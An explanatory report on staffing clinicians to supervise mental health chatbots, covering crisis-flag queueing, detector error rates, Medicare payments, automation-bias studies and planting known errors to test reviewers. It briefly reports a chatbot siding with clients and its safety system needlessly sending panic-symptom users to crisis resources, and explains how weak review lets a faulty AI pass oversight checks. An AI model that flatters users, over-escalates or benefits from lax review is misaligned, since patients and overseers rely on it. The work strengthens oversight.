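Reading every conversation at 4 minutes each takes 2,000 hours a week, or 80 clinicians, a supervision ratio of 1:125. Four minutes is enough to read about 960 words at an ordinary speed, with no time to open the patient's file. According to the National Law Review, opponents of California's vetoed SB 903 argued that it would burden clinicians by making them consistently sign off on even routine AI activity, a reasonable objection given the cost at this scale.

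Most operators would rely on flags instead. Suppose 0.2% of conversations, or 60 a week, involve a true crisis, and the detector flags 90% of these (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 98% of the other conversations (its specificity). It then flags 54 crises and misses 6. It also flags 2% of the 29,940 conversations without a crisis, or 599 false alarms. Clinicians receive about 653 flags a week, and only about one in twelve is a true crisis.

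Reviewing the flags takes 163 hours at 15 minutes each. Reviewing a random 10% sample of all conversations takes another 200 hours at 4 minutes each. The total of 363 hours requires about 14.5 clinicians, a ratio of about 1:690.

The sample uses more than half of this time but is a poor way to find the six missed crises. It would include an average of 0.6 of them a week, and none in about half of all weeks. Clinicians would spend about 333 hours on sampling for every missed crisis they found, compared with about 3 hours on flags for every real crisis they found.

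A much smaller sample is enough to measure how often the chatbot makes mistakes. By reading 400 conversations a week, clinicians could estimate a 5% error rate to within about 2 percentage points. This would take 27 hours instead of 200, so in theory the operator would need seven fewer clinicians.

### How long a flag waits

Most of that saving disappears once the operator accounts for when the flags arrive. Suppose they arrive at random, at the same average rate day and night. The rate is 3.9 an hour, and a clinician who spends 15 minutes on each flag can handle 4 an hour, so one clinician on duty at all times looks just sufficient.

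The standard queueing model for this situation, called M/M/1, gives a very different impression:

*Mean wait = minutes per flag × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)*

Here ρ is the share of time the clinician is busy, which is 97.1%. The mean wait is 34 times 15 minutes, or 8.5 hours. About 6% of flags would wait more than a day, including about three of the week's 54 real crises. With so little spare time, the backlog from one busy evening can take days to clear, and the clinician cannot work ahead during quiet hours.

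With two clinicians on duty, each is busy 48.6% of the time. The formula for two clinicians uses ρ² ÷ (1 − ρ²) instead of ρ ÷ (1 − ρ), and the mean wait falls to about 5 minutes. Clinicians would respond to roughly two-thirds of flags immediately.

Keeping one clinician on duty all week takes 168 hours, or 6.7 clinicians, and keeping two takes 13.4. Flags fill less than half of the two clinicians' time on duty, so the clinicians could read most of the 10% sample between flags. The 14.5 clinicians in the example are enough to keep two people on duty day and night, if they accept night and weekend shifts and stop reading samples whenever a flag arrives. An operator that cut the sample to 400 conversations would still need 13.4 clinicians to keep two on duty, so it would save about one clinician rather than seven.

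Small services need more clinicians per user, so a ratio that is safe for a large operator can leave a small one with nobody on duty at night. A service with 1,000 users and the same habits would get 65 flags a week, which by the formula requires about 1.5 clinicians. But keeping even one on duty day and night takes 6.7, a ratio of about 1:150. A small clinic would probably have to share a night team with other clinics, use on-call staff or close the chatbot at night.

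The model also underestimates waits in some respects. If flags arrived twice as often in the evening, two clinicians would be as busy during those hours as one was before. Cases also vary in length, and greater variation means longer waits. In *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support*, moderators took an average of 245 seconds to share crisis resources after their last assessment question, with a standard deviation of 557 seconds. If the time per flag varied to that degree in the example, the mean wait with one clinician would triple to about 26 hours.

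### More flags, or more serious ones

A small change in the detector's specificity has a large effect on staffing. The table keeps the other inputs from the example, including the 10% sample.

| Specificity | Flags per week | Share that are real | Clinicians needed | Users per clinician | Mean wait, one on duty | Mean wait, two on duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 353 | 15% | 11.5 | 870 | 17 minutes | 1 minute |
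| 98% | 653 | 8% | 14.5 | 690 | 8.5 hours | 5 minutes |
| 97% | 952 | 6% | 17.5 | 570 | Backlog keeps growing | 15 minutes |
| 95% | 1,551 | 3% | 23.5 | 425 | Backlog keeps growing | Backlog keeps growing |

If an operator has one clinician on duty, a software update that lowers specificity by one percentage point could increase waits from 17 minutes to 8.5 hours, even with the same number of users and real crises.

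Severity matters because real crises take longer than false alarms. A clinician may dismiss a flagged song lyric in a few minutes but spend two hours phoning a patient, finding a relative, arranging care and writing it up. If false alarms take 10 minutes and real crises take two hours, the 653 flags require 208 hours of work a week. A week has only 168 hours, so one clinician on duty around the clock could not keep up.

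A sicker group of patients changes the numbers much more. If true crises occur in 2% of conversations instead of 0.2%, the detector raises 1,128 flags, and almost half are real. With the same handling times, the flags take 1,178 hours, or 47 clinicians, compared with about 8 before. The detector also misses 60 crises a week. A staffing ratio from a wellness app would be dangerous in a program for people who have just left a psychiatric hospital.

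Operators can also sort flags by urgency. If software marks 10% of the example's flags as urgent and the one clinician on duty always takes those first, urgent flags wait about 16 minutes on average, while the rest wait 9.4 hours. This shortens urgent waits without adding clinicians, but it relies on the software to recognize urgency. If a patient hints at suicide and the software marks the flag as routine, that patient will wait longer on average than if the flags had not been sorted.

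Real services have seen similar gains. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes a national telehealth company whose patients could message their clinicians. Before the company introduced a crisis detector, responses took more than 9 hours on average. Afterward, the median time from a crisis message to a specialist's assessment was 8 to 13 minutes, depending on the day. Most of that was software delay, since specialists typically looked at an alert within a minute.

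An online peer support service had a more mixed result. According to *Improving Moderator Responsiveness in Online Peer Support Through Automated Triage*, the median reply time for crisis posts fell from 2 hours 23 minutes to 47 minutes when software began sorting posts by severity, and to 29 minutes after moderators received training. Replies to the least urgent posts slowed from 22 to 33 minutes after the training, but were still slightly faster than before the service used the software.

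### Estimating the flag rate

The flag rate is the hardest input to guess. The best published figures for a therapy chatbot come from *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), a study of Slingshot AI's chatbot Ash. Several of the researchers work for Slingshot. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing which ones the software had flagged, and found suicidal or self-harm content in six (1%). The software had flagged all six, plus five others.

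At that rate, the example's 30,000 conversations would produce 550 flags a week, more than half of them real. That share is much higher than one in twelve, partly because the study counted any suicidal or self-harm content, not only crises. Because the study had only six cases, the detector's true sensitivity could be as low as 54%. The conversations also came only from users who had agreed to share their data for research.

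The same study shows how staffing can determine the flag rate. The detector examined each conversation four times. In September 2025, a conversation counted as flagged if any of the four runs found a risk, and 576 of 10,000 did. Clinicians had to read only the 276 that a separate safety system had missed, but that still produced more false alarms than they could keep reviewing. For December's conversations, Slingshot required three runs to agree, and the detector flagged 224 of 10,000. In the example, the first rule would produce 1,728 flags a week and the second 672, so the first would require more than 10 additional clinicians.

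Stamatis and colleagues had some evidence that the stricter rule was safe. In September, 318 of the 576 conversations had been flagged by only one or two runs. Clinicians read the ones among these that the separate safety system had missed, and found no user at risk who had gone without crisis resources. An operator without such evidence could make the same change just to hide a staff shortage. The workload would look manageable, and nobody would see the additional patients the detector missed. Operators should therefore record who changed a threshold, why, and what they tested first.

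Detectors often perform very differently outside the laboratory. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a crisis filter from the health technology company Verily. Its specificity was 99.2% on Verily's own simulated messages but 85.9% on messages from an outside dataset. In the example's conversations, the first rate would produce about 300 flags a week, which would take 3 clinicians to answer, and the second would produce about 4,300, which would take 43.

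The telehealth company's detector, by contrast, had a higher specificity on ordinary messages than in its first test. Swaminathan and colleagues measured a specificity of 12% on that test set, which they had filled with messages sent shortly before real crises. On a month of ordinary messages it was 97%, and about two-thirds of the flags were correct. Tests that make a detector look better or worse than it is in practice are a poor basis for hiring. An operator needs to run the detector on its own patients' conversations for a few weeks, with extra clinicians available, and count the flags.

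The number of clinicians needed also depends on the AI model. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), three leading models classified the same 3,000 test items and flagged 10.7%, 12.0% and 16.2% of them as crises. Their classifications mostly matched, but an operator that switched from the model that flagged the fewest items to the one that flagged the most would send its clinicians about 50% more flags.

Flags stop saving labor when the detector raises too many of them. If handling a flag takes 15 minutes and reading a conversation takes 4, reading everything takes less time once the detector flags more than 27% of conversations. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) compared two methods of checking chatbot conversations and found false crisis alarm rates above that level in one test, at 28% and 48%. Everyday conversations would probably set off far fewer false alarms.

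### How much time clinicians spend now

In the example, clinicians spend an average of 2.2 minutes a week on each user if they review only flagged and sampled material, and 12 minutes if they read everything.

The closest comparison is guided internet therapy, in which patients work through online lessons while a therapist checks their exercises and writes to them. Early trials reported very little therapist time. Therapists in *Internet-versus group-administered cognitive behaviour therapy for panic disorder in a psychiatric setting* spent 35 minutes per patient answering emails over the whole treatment, compared with 6 hours per patient in group therapy. Later trials reported more. Psychologists spent about 16 minutes per patient per week in *Cost-effectiveness of internet-based cognitive–behavioural therapy and physical exercise for depression*, and therapists, most of them graduate students,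 spent 24 minutes per patient per week in *The unified protocol as an internet-based intervention for emotional disorders*.

Brunner, Støme and Kenter (2026) combined 54 studies in *Therapists' time allocation in guided digital mental health interventions*. Therapists spent a median of about 147 minutes per patient, and programs lasted 10.6 weeks on average, so a typical patient got about 14 minutes a week. The mean was higher, at 215 minutes, because a few programs with many live sessions took much more time. At the median rate, a clinician with 25 hours a week for this work could support about 110 patients at a time.

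Even that is probably too many, since 48 of the 54 studies counted only direct work with patients, such as calls, messages and checking progress. Brunner and colleagues also asked nine therapists at an online clinic in Bergen, Norway, to log all the time they spent on individual patients in a typical week. The therapists spent 55 minutes per patient, less than 15 of them on the treatment platform. Diagnostic interviews, medical records, meetings and contact with other professionals took up most of the rest. At that rate, 25 hours covers only 27 patients.

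This was one small clinic, and almost a third of its patients were in an adult ADHD program. But its platform time is very close to the median in the published studies, which suggests that those studies miss similar work. An operator that measures only how long transcripts stay open on a clinician's screen will miss it too.

Collaborative care is another useful comparison. A care manager, usually a nurse or social worker, follows patients with depression or anxiety in a primary care clinic, and a psychiatrist reviews the caseload every week. Medicare's main billing codes for this work are based on 70 minutes of care per patient in the first month and 60 minutes in each later month, when the average is about 14 minutes a week. A full-time care manager commonly follows 50 to 100 patients, or fewer if they are very ill.

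At a ratio of 1:690, each clinician covers far more people than a care manager or online therapist does. That doesn't make the staffing negligent, because care managers and online therapists help treat their patients, while the clinicians in the example mainly watch for trouble. Many chatbot users also have milder problems, or none that a clinician would diagnose. But an operator with this ratio should not describe its service as guided therapy.

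AI can deliver much of the treatment. *Combining Artificial Intelligence and Human Support in Mental Health* (Palmer, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) studied an anxiety program from the British company ieso. An AI-driven chatbot delivered mostly prewritten material, and clinicians spent an average of 97 minutes with each of the 299 participants. Anxiety fell by about as much as in similar patients who had face-to-face therapy, although the study did not randomly assign people to the two treatments.

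The initial assessment, held before the program began, averaged 66 of the 97 minutes. Only 46 participants had a review appointment with a clinician during the program, which averages 5 minutes per participant across the whole group. The assessments had already excluded people at significant risk, and research coordinators (whose time is not in the total) called everyone every two weeks. An operator that planned for the same 5 minutes would also need the assessments and calls to provide a comparable service.

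### Whether checking is faster than writing

An early study of more than 10,000 replies in primary care, summarized in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, found that doctors with access to AI-drafted replies to patients' messages spent more time reading and no less time replying. This is evidence against the assumption, which operators sometimes make, that a clinician can approve an AI's message much faster than they could write one.

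Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, found much the same at a Dutch hospital. Doctors who used a substantial part of the draft took a median of 153 seconds per message, compared with 157 for those who wrote from scratch. Those who used the draft wrote faster but spent 53 seconds reading before they began, compared with 34 for the others. Only three of the 919 messages came from psychiatry, where reading might well take longer.

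Newer findings are much the same. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies from 2023 to 2025 of AI-drafted messages. In real clinics, doctors often ignored the drafts and almost always had to edit those they used, and the time savings were inconsistent. Longer documents take longer to check. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, cites simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note.

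These times would make it very expensive to have clinicians approve a chatbot's replies before release. If each conversation in the example contained ten replies and a clinician spent 53 seconds on each reply, the operator would need about 177 clinicians, or one for every 57 users. Patients would also wait nearly a minute for every reply, even if a clinician was always free.

### What Medicare's payments buy

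If an hour of review costs the operator $90, including benefits and the clinician's paid time on other duties, the example's 14.5 clinicians cost about $170 per user per year. Reading everything would cost about $936 per user. The $90 is again illustrative, and a psychiatrist would cost far more.

Medicare, the American public insurance program for people over 65 and some people with disabilities, has had billing codes for digital mental health treatment since January 2025. Noridian's *Understanding Digital Mental Health Treatments*, a guide from one of the contractors that process Medicare claims, lists three. G0552 covers the device and teaching the patient to use it, G0553 the first 20 minutes of treatment management in a month, and G0554 each additional 20 minutes. The practitioner must prescribe an FDA-cleared device and use it alongside other behavioral health care.

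According to HCPCS Data's *HCPCS Code G0554*, time spent reviewing data from the device, including what the patient has entered, counts toward G0554. The code also requires at least one live exchange with the patient or caregiver that month, so a clinician who only reads transcripts cannot bill it.

AAPC, an organization for medical coders, estimated that G0553 would pay $20.06 in 2025. That estimate covers only the clinician's work, which Medicare values at 0.62 units, so the full payment is probably higher. Holland & Knight's *CMS Releases CY 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule* (2025) gives a rate of $33.40 per unit for most clinicians in 2026, which makes the work portion $20.71. Frieden's *Physician Groups Give Mixed Reviews on Medicare Fee Schedule Final Rule* (2026) reports that the rate will fall by 2.31% in 2027, so the work portion will be about $20.23 if its value stays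 the same.

At $90 an hour, $20.71 buys 14 minutes. The work portion alone covers the 20 minutes it is for only if the clinician costs less than about $62 an hour. The 20-minute threshold is also a problem for thinly staffed services. A user with one flag and one sampled conversation in a month takes 19 minutes of clinician time, and most users take much less. If every user received a billable 20 minutes each month, a clinician with 25 hours a week could supervise about 325 users, less than half as many as in the example.

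Few chatbots qualify for these codes because most do not have FDA clearance. In 2026, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, extended the codes to digital devices for ADHD, but this extension does not cover general therapy chatbots. G0552 also has no national price. Medicare's regional contractors set the price, and HealthLeaders quotes a critic who calls the process "opaque" and inconsistent.

A related Medicare rule could come to affect operators that hire outside reviewers. National Law Review's *CMS Finalizes Remote Monitoring Guardrails for 2027* (2026) reports that from January 2029 Medicare will pay for remote monitoring only if the clinical staff who do it are direct employees of the billing practitioner or practice. The rule covers remote monitoring codes, not G0553. If CMS later extended the rule to digital mental health treatment, a practice could no longer bill Medicare for the time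 a staffing company's clinicians spend reviewing its transcripts.

Medicare's ACCESS model, which began in July 2026, pays organizations a fixed amount per patient instead of paying for time. CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* sets the behavioral health payment at up to $180 for a patient's first year and $90 for a follow-on year. Medicare pays 80% and the patient owes 20%, which the organization may waive. Medicare withholds half of its share until the year is over and it has checked the results, so it pays at most $72 of the first-year amount before then.

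| Payment | Amount | Clinician minutes at $90 an hour | Minutes per patient per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| G0553, work portion in 2026 | $20.71 a month | 14 a month | 3.2 |
| ACCESS, full first year | $180 | 120 | 2.3 |
| ACCESS, first year with the patient's share waived | $144 | 96 | 1.8 |
| ACCESS, Medicare's first-year payments before results | $72 | 48 | 0.9 |
| ACCESS, full follow-on year | $90 | 60 | 1.2 |

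The full first-year payment would just cover the example's 2.2 minutes a week, leaving about $10 per patient for software, administration and other costs. The follow-on payment would cover about half of that clinician time. Neither comes close to paying for 12 minutes a week, and even the 147 minutes of a typical guided internet therapy course would cost $220, more than either payment. The 97 minutes of clinician time in ieso's program would cost about $146, which fits within the first-year payment but leaves little for the coordinators.

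Becker's Behavioral Health's *‘The economics just don’t work’* quotes in its title someone who had welcomed the ACCESS model until the rates came out. Organizations in ACCESS also give up ordinary Medicare billing for the patients they enroll, so they can't bill G0553 for them as well. CMS can reduce an organization's payment if other providers bill Medicare for starting digital mental health treatment with too many of its enrolled patients.

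According to the consulting firm Milliman, the patient's regular doctor, as the referring clinician, can bill $30 for reviewing updates and coordinating care, at most once every four months. At $90 an hour, that pays for 20 minutes, which is reasonable for reading a progress report but far too little for following the patient's conversations.

A fixed payment gives operators a reason to cut clinician time, since they keep whatever they don't spend, but the outcome rules give them a reason to limit those cuts. An organization earns full payment only if at least half of its patients meet every required target, and patients who drop out of contact count as failures. In ieso's study, 32% of participants never completed the final questionnaires. At that dropout rate, about 74% of the remaining patients would have to meet the targets. Research cited by Brunner and colleagues found that patients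 are more likely to stay with a digital program when a therapist supports them. An operator that cuts clinician time too far could therefore lose more in withheld payments than it saves in wages.

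## Testing whether the reviewers catch errors

In the staffing example, clinicians recognized every crisis in the conversations they opened. If they recognized only three in four, they would dismiss 13 or 14 of the 54 real crises that the software flagged each week, more than twice as many as the 6 it missed. The operator couldn't find these errors in the review logs, because a wrongly dismissed flag looks the same there as a rightly dismissed one. It has to test its reviewers on cases it already knows the answers to.

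### Why a careful reader misses things

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of mistake that automation bias causes. In an error of commission, a clinician follows the AI's wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, for example by approving a treatment plan that ignores the patient's drinking. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the AI didn't prompt them to, for example by skipping a worrying conversation that the AI didn't flag.

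According to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, heavy workloads, complex tasks and short deadlines make automation bias more likely, and no remedy reliably removes it.

Serious errors are also rare. Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026), in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, compiled thousands of mental health chatbot replies and found invented facts in 1.97% of one set and missing critical information in 3.68% of another. At the first rate, a reviewer would read about 50 replies to encounter one invented fact. Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, argue that reviewing every output therefore becomes less reliable as the AI improves. They cite research in which even highly motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than 30 minutes. Reading transcripts at one's own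 pace may be less tiring than watching a display, so the 30-minute figure is only a rough guide. Three of the five researchers on Scult's paper work for Grow Therapy, whose AI coaching tool would cost far more to run if clinicians read every conversation.

Fluent writing also hides errors. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care message conversations, which found that AI drafts often missed clinical context. Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, said AI can "sound like a doctor but not think like one".

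Missing information may be the hardest fault to see. In an example from Hussain and colleagues, a user mentions thoughts of self-harm and the chatbot suggests talking to a friend or family member. The advice is sensible, but the reply gives no crisis line and doesn't ask whether the user is safe. An AI-written summary can also seem complete when it leaves out a patient's goodbye to their family.

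### Experiments with faulty AI output

In the experiment most like approving a chatbot's messages, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The doctors could edit each draft before "sending" it. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one dealt with all four. At least 13 of the 20 missed each faulty draft. Yet 90% of the doctors considered the drafts trustworthy and 75% thought they were safe to use, so asking reviewers whether they trust a tool is a poor way to check it.

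Doctors trained to evaluate AI output can still be misled by its errors. In a 2025 randomized trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional help from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received ChatGPT's unaltered suggestions, and half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95% interval 8 to 20). If those averages cover all six cases, the gap was probably larger on the three with errors.

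About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, notes that the trial had no untrained group. The trial therefore can't show how much worse the doctors would have done without the course.

Sánchez also describes two mammography experiments. In one, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share they rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. In the other, ten British breast-screening readers looked at cancers the AI had missed. They caught a median of 71% working alone, but only 39% with the AI's prompts. Most chatbot conversations are not flagged, and clinicians may similarly read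 these less carefully than they would without the software. Both experiments included far more AI errors than clinicians would normally see, so they show that AI errors can mislead experts, but not how often this happens in practice.

There is less evidence from mental health care. In 2021, Maia Jacobs and colleagues found that wrong recommendations from a machine-learning tool could make clinicians' choice of antidepressants less accurate. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), Leroy, Lee and colleagues asked 21 pediatric clinicians to judge whether children in real case records had autism. About half had finished their medical training. Each clinician judged four cases, two of them with software that highlighted relevant behavior and suggested a diagnosis.

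When the software was wrong, none of the trainees' decisions were correct, compared with 67% of the trained clinicians' decisions. When it was right, trainees were correct 69% of the time and trained clinicians 56%. Confidence was high in both situations. The percentages imply that only about ten decisions involved wrong advice, so the gap between trainees and trained clinicians is very uncertain. It is still a reason to test the most junior staff before assigning them transcript review.

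Hussain and colleagues tested how well people spot faults in chatbot replies. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of faults a reader finds with the share of the reader's flags that are correct. Nine licensed mental health providers scored 0.43, while 17 patients scored 0.62. Those figures leave out anyone who scored below 0.2, so the full group did worse. The providers' low score suggests that a license alone is weak evidence that someone can spot a chatbot's errors. It doesn't prove that patients would make better supervisors, because patients and caregivers had helped decide which replies were faulty.

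One real-world trial is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient with notes by doctors who didn't. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, which is evidence that the doctors weren't copying the assessment wholesale. The comparison does not show what they would have done with a seriously wrong assessment.

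### Where clinicians did better with AI

AI has helped in some settings. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, AI-supported mammogram reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. It also cut the reading workload by 44%. By contrast, in a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors scored about the same on complex written cases with GPT-4 (76%) as without it (74%), although GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

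Sánchez suggests that the difference comes from how easily a clinician can check the output. A radiologist can look at a marked spot on a scan, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much of the same reasoning as making one. This is still a hypothesis, but designers of mental health tools could try making outputs easier to check. A clinician can quickly check an alert that quotes the line "I gave my dog to my sister" against the transcript, but a summary that says "low risk, engaged in treatment" takes longer to verify.

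How clinicians and AI work together also matters. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, used the same cases as Goh and colleagues, with a customized version of GPT-4. The clinician and the AI each analyzed the case, then the system listed where they agreed and disagreed and critiqued each diagnosis. The 70 clinicians scored 82% or 85%, depending on whether they or the AI went first, compared with 75% using conventional resources. So AI can improve open-ended reasoning, at least when the software is set up to compare two opinions.

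An AI tool can raise average accuracy and still mislead people when it is wrong. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested 13 Spanish family doctors in 260 simulated consultations. The doctors listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of cases with AI and 62% without it. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, 56% of doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis, compared with 39% of those who couldn't. The latter difference was not statistically significant, but the study was small and the other experiments found a difference in the same direction.

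Much of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from differences in how often the AI was wrong. A clinic that supervises a chatbot needs to know both how well clinicians resist bad advice, which researchers measure by planting errors, and the tool's average benefit, which they measure by testing a mostly accurate system.

### Planting known errors

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a way to test people's judgment of AI output in science, and notes that using it in patient care would require clinical cases and clinical judges. A clinic could adapt it as follows:

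1. Collect conversations, summaries and draft plans that two senior clinicians have independently judged to be sound. They can be simulated, or real ones with identifying details removed and the necessary permission.
2. Add one known fault to each of about 60 of them, such as a missed hint of suicide, invented medication advice or a summary that omits a threat. Keep the original version for comparison, and grade the fault's severity before anyone is tested.
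3. Mix the faulty items into the ordinary queue at the usual pace, along with some sound ones to measure false alarms. Reviewers should know that tests happen but not when. Use dummy patient accounts, so that nobody calls a real patient or sends the police to their home.
4. Record whether the reviewer found the specific fault, what they did about it and how long they took.
5. Have a second clinician review some of the same items without seeing the first clinician's decision.
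6. For real flags, check later whether someone reached the patient and what happened next.

Suppose reviewers catch 45 of 60 planted errors, or 75%. A standard formula for the uncertainty, called the Wilson interval, is:

*(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)*

With *p* = 0.75, *n* = 60 and *z* = 1.96, the 95% interval runs from about 63% to 84%. The result rules out a team that catches nearly everything, but it can't distinguish one that misses a sixth of errors from one that misses a third. Breaking the result down by severity could reveal a more serious problem:

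| Severity | Planted | Caught | Share caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor, such as a clumsy or irrelevant reply | 20 | 18 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| Moderate, such as poor advice about sleep medication | 20 | 15 | 75% | 53% to 89% |
| Severe, such as a missed hint of suicide | 20 | 12 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| All | 60 | 45 | 75% | 63% to 84% |

In this example, reviewers are better at noticing awkward writing than danger, a difference the overall figure of 75% doesn't show. The intervals are wide, so the clinic should run a larger test of severe errors before drawing firm conclusions about them. This is feasible because 60 items at four minutes each take only four hours to review. Halving the width of the intervals would take about four times as many items, or 16 hours. The intervals are also calculated as if each item were a separate test. If one tired clinician accounts for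 most of the misses, the results reflect that person's performance more than the team's.

Planted errors should be rare enough not to change how reviewers read. In Biro's experiment, 22% of drafts were faulty, and a reviewer who finds faults that often is likely to stay suspicious. In the staffing example, the 10% sample contains about 12,000 conversations over four weeks, so 60 planted errors would make up 0.5% of it.

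The time records help explain why reviewers miss errors. A clinician who clears a 960-word conversation in 20 seconds can't have read it all. But if clinicians who take four minutes miss just as many errors, the clinic should look at their training, their instructions or the information on their screens before blaming speed.

Tests with planted errors measure only how well reviewers detect the kinds of error that someone thought to plant, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out. Ordinary review can reveal other kinds. Grow Therapy's clinicians noticed that its chatbot tended to side with clients in conflicts with other people, and that its safety system was unnecessarily sending people with panic symptoms to crisis resources. A clinic can add each new fault to its next test. Whenever a patient is hospitalized after a crisis, it can also check whether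 anyone had reviewed the patient's recent conversations.

### When two reviewers disagree

Comparing two reviewers' findings can help estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose one clinician finds 30 errors in a batch of transcripts, another finds 25, and 20 of these are the same. Together they have found 35. If they worked independently, the estimated total is 30 × 25 ÷ 20, or 37.5, so both missed two or three. The true number is probably higher, because reviewers tend to miss the same subtle errors.

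This calculation requires some agreement among clinicians about what counts as an error, and that agreement may not exist. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI-written mental health replies using the same criteria. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, well below the usual minimum of 0.40, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Some were consistently stricter than others, so averaging more opinions would not have resolved the disagreement.

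Clinicians agreed more closely in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), with a score of 0.77 when they rated how chatbots handled suicide risk. They were judging specific behavior in simulated conversations, which is probably easier than rating general quality. The two studies may also have calculated agreement differently, so their scores are only roughly comparable. A clinic whose reviewers often disagree should write clearer criteria before it disciplines anyone for missing errors.

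### What an override rate can tell an operator

The override rate is the share of AI outputs that clinicians reject or change. It is easy to track, but a rate near zero could mean that the AI is nearly always right or that clinicians aren't reading the outputs. Sánchez adds other innocent explanations, such as easy cases or a workflow that gives clinicians no opportunity to disagree. A high rate isn't necessarily good either, because clinicians who are tired of alerts may dismiss them without much thought.

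The arithmetic shows why the rate is ambiguous:

*Override rate = AI error rate × share of errors caught + share of outputs that are sound × share of sound outputs changed*

If clinicians never change correct outputs, an override rate of 2% could mean that the AI is wrong 2% of the time and they catch every error, or that it is wrong 10% of the time and they catch one error in five.

This ambiguity could affect Utah's pilot with Legion Health, where the AI can leave the first stage if physicians disagree with no more than four of its first 250 renewals. Suppose 5% of its renewals are wrong. Physicians who caught every error would disagree with 12 or 13 on average, and the AI would have less than a 1% chance of passing. Physicians who caught only a third of the errors, like the doctors in Biro's experiment, would disagree with about four, and the AI would pass about 60% of the time. Careless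 review therefore makes the AI more likely to advance to a stage with less review. Utah could reduce this risk by planting errors among the 250 renewals and requiring physicians to catch most of them.

An operator can estimate the AI's real error rate by dividing the rate of justified overrides by the share of planted errors that clinicians catch. If clinicians correctly override 3% of outputs and catch 75% of planted errors, the AI's real error rate is about 4%. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. The operator also needs a second clinician to check whether the overrides were right. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) similarly recommends looking at the quality of overrides, along with escalation rates and whether reviewers were able to change the outcome.

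### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers make their own judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation. The mock-jury results suggest that doing so could help a clinician in court.

The evidence that judging first improves decisions is mixed. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in overall scores between clinicians who judged the case first and those who saw the AI's analysis first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher. But the AI in that trial was usually right, and following good advice improves scores. The trial did not test whether judging first protects patients when the AI is wrong, which is the main reason to judge first.

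A clinician who gives a diagnosis first can also influence the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI listed all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it was given them, compared with 3% when it wasn't. A clinic that wants two independent opinions should therefore keep each one hidden until both are recorded.

Better direct evidence supports putting a warning next to the AI's answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomized trial in which 72 doctors trained in using AI judged six cases with optional ChatGPT suggestions. The suggestions for three cases contained deliberate errors. Some doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT usually was and a traffic-light rating of each suggestion, based on the average of three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).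 That is a useful improvement, but the trial tested both cues together and can't show which one helped.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends asking reviewers to give reasons when they agree with the AI as well as when they disagree. Many systems prompt for reasons only when reviewers disagree, which makes approval easier. A short note such as "patient denied a plan, see line 42" is harder to write without opening the transcript. Writing one for every routine approval would take a lot of time, so a clinic might require approval notes only for higher-risk patients and audit a sample of the other approvals.

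### Breaks, rotation and practice without AI

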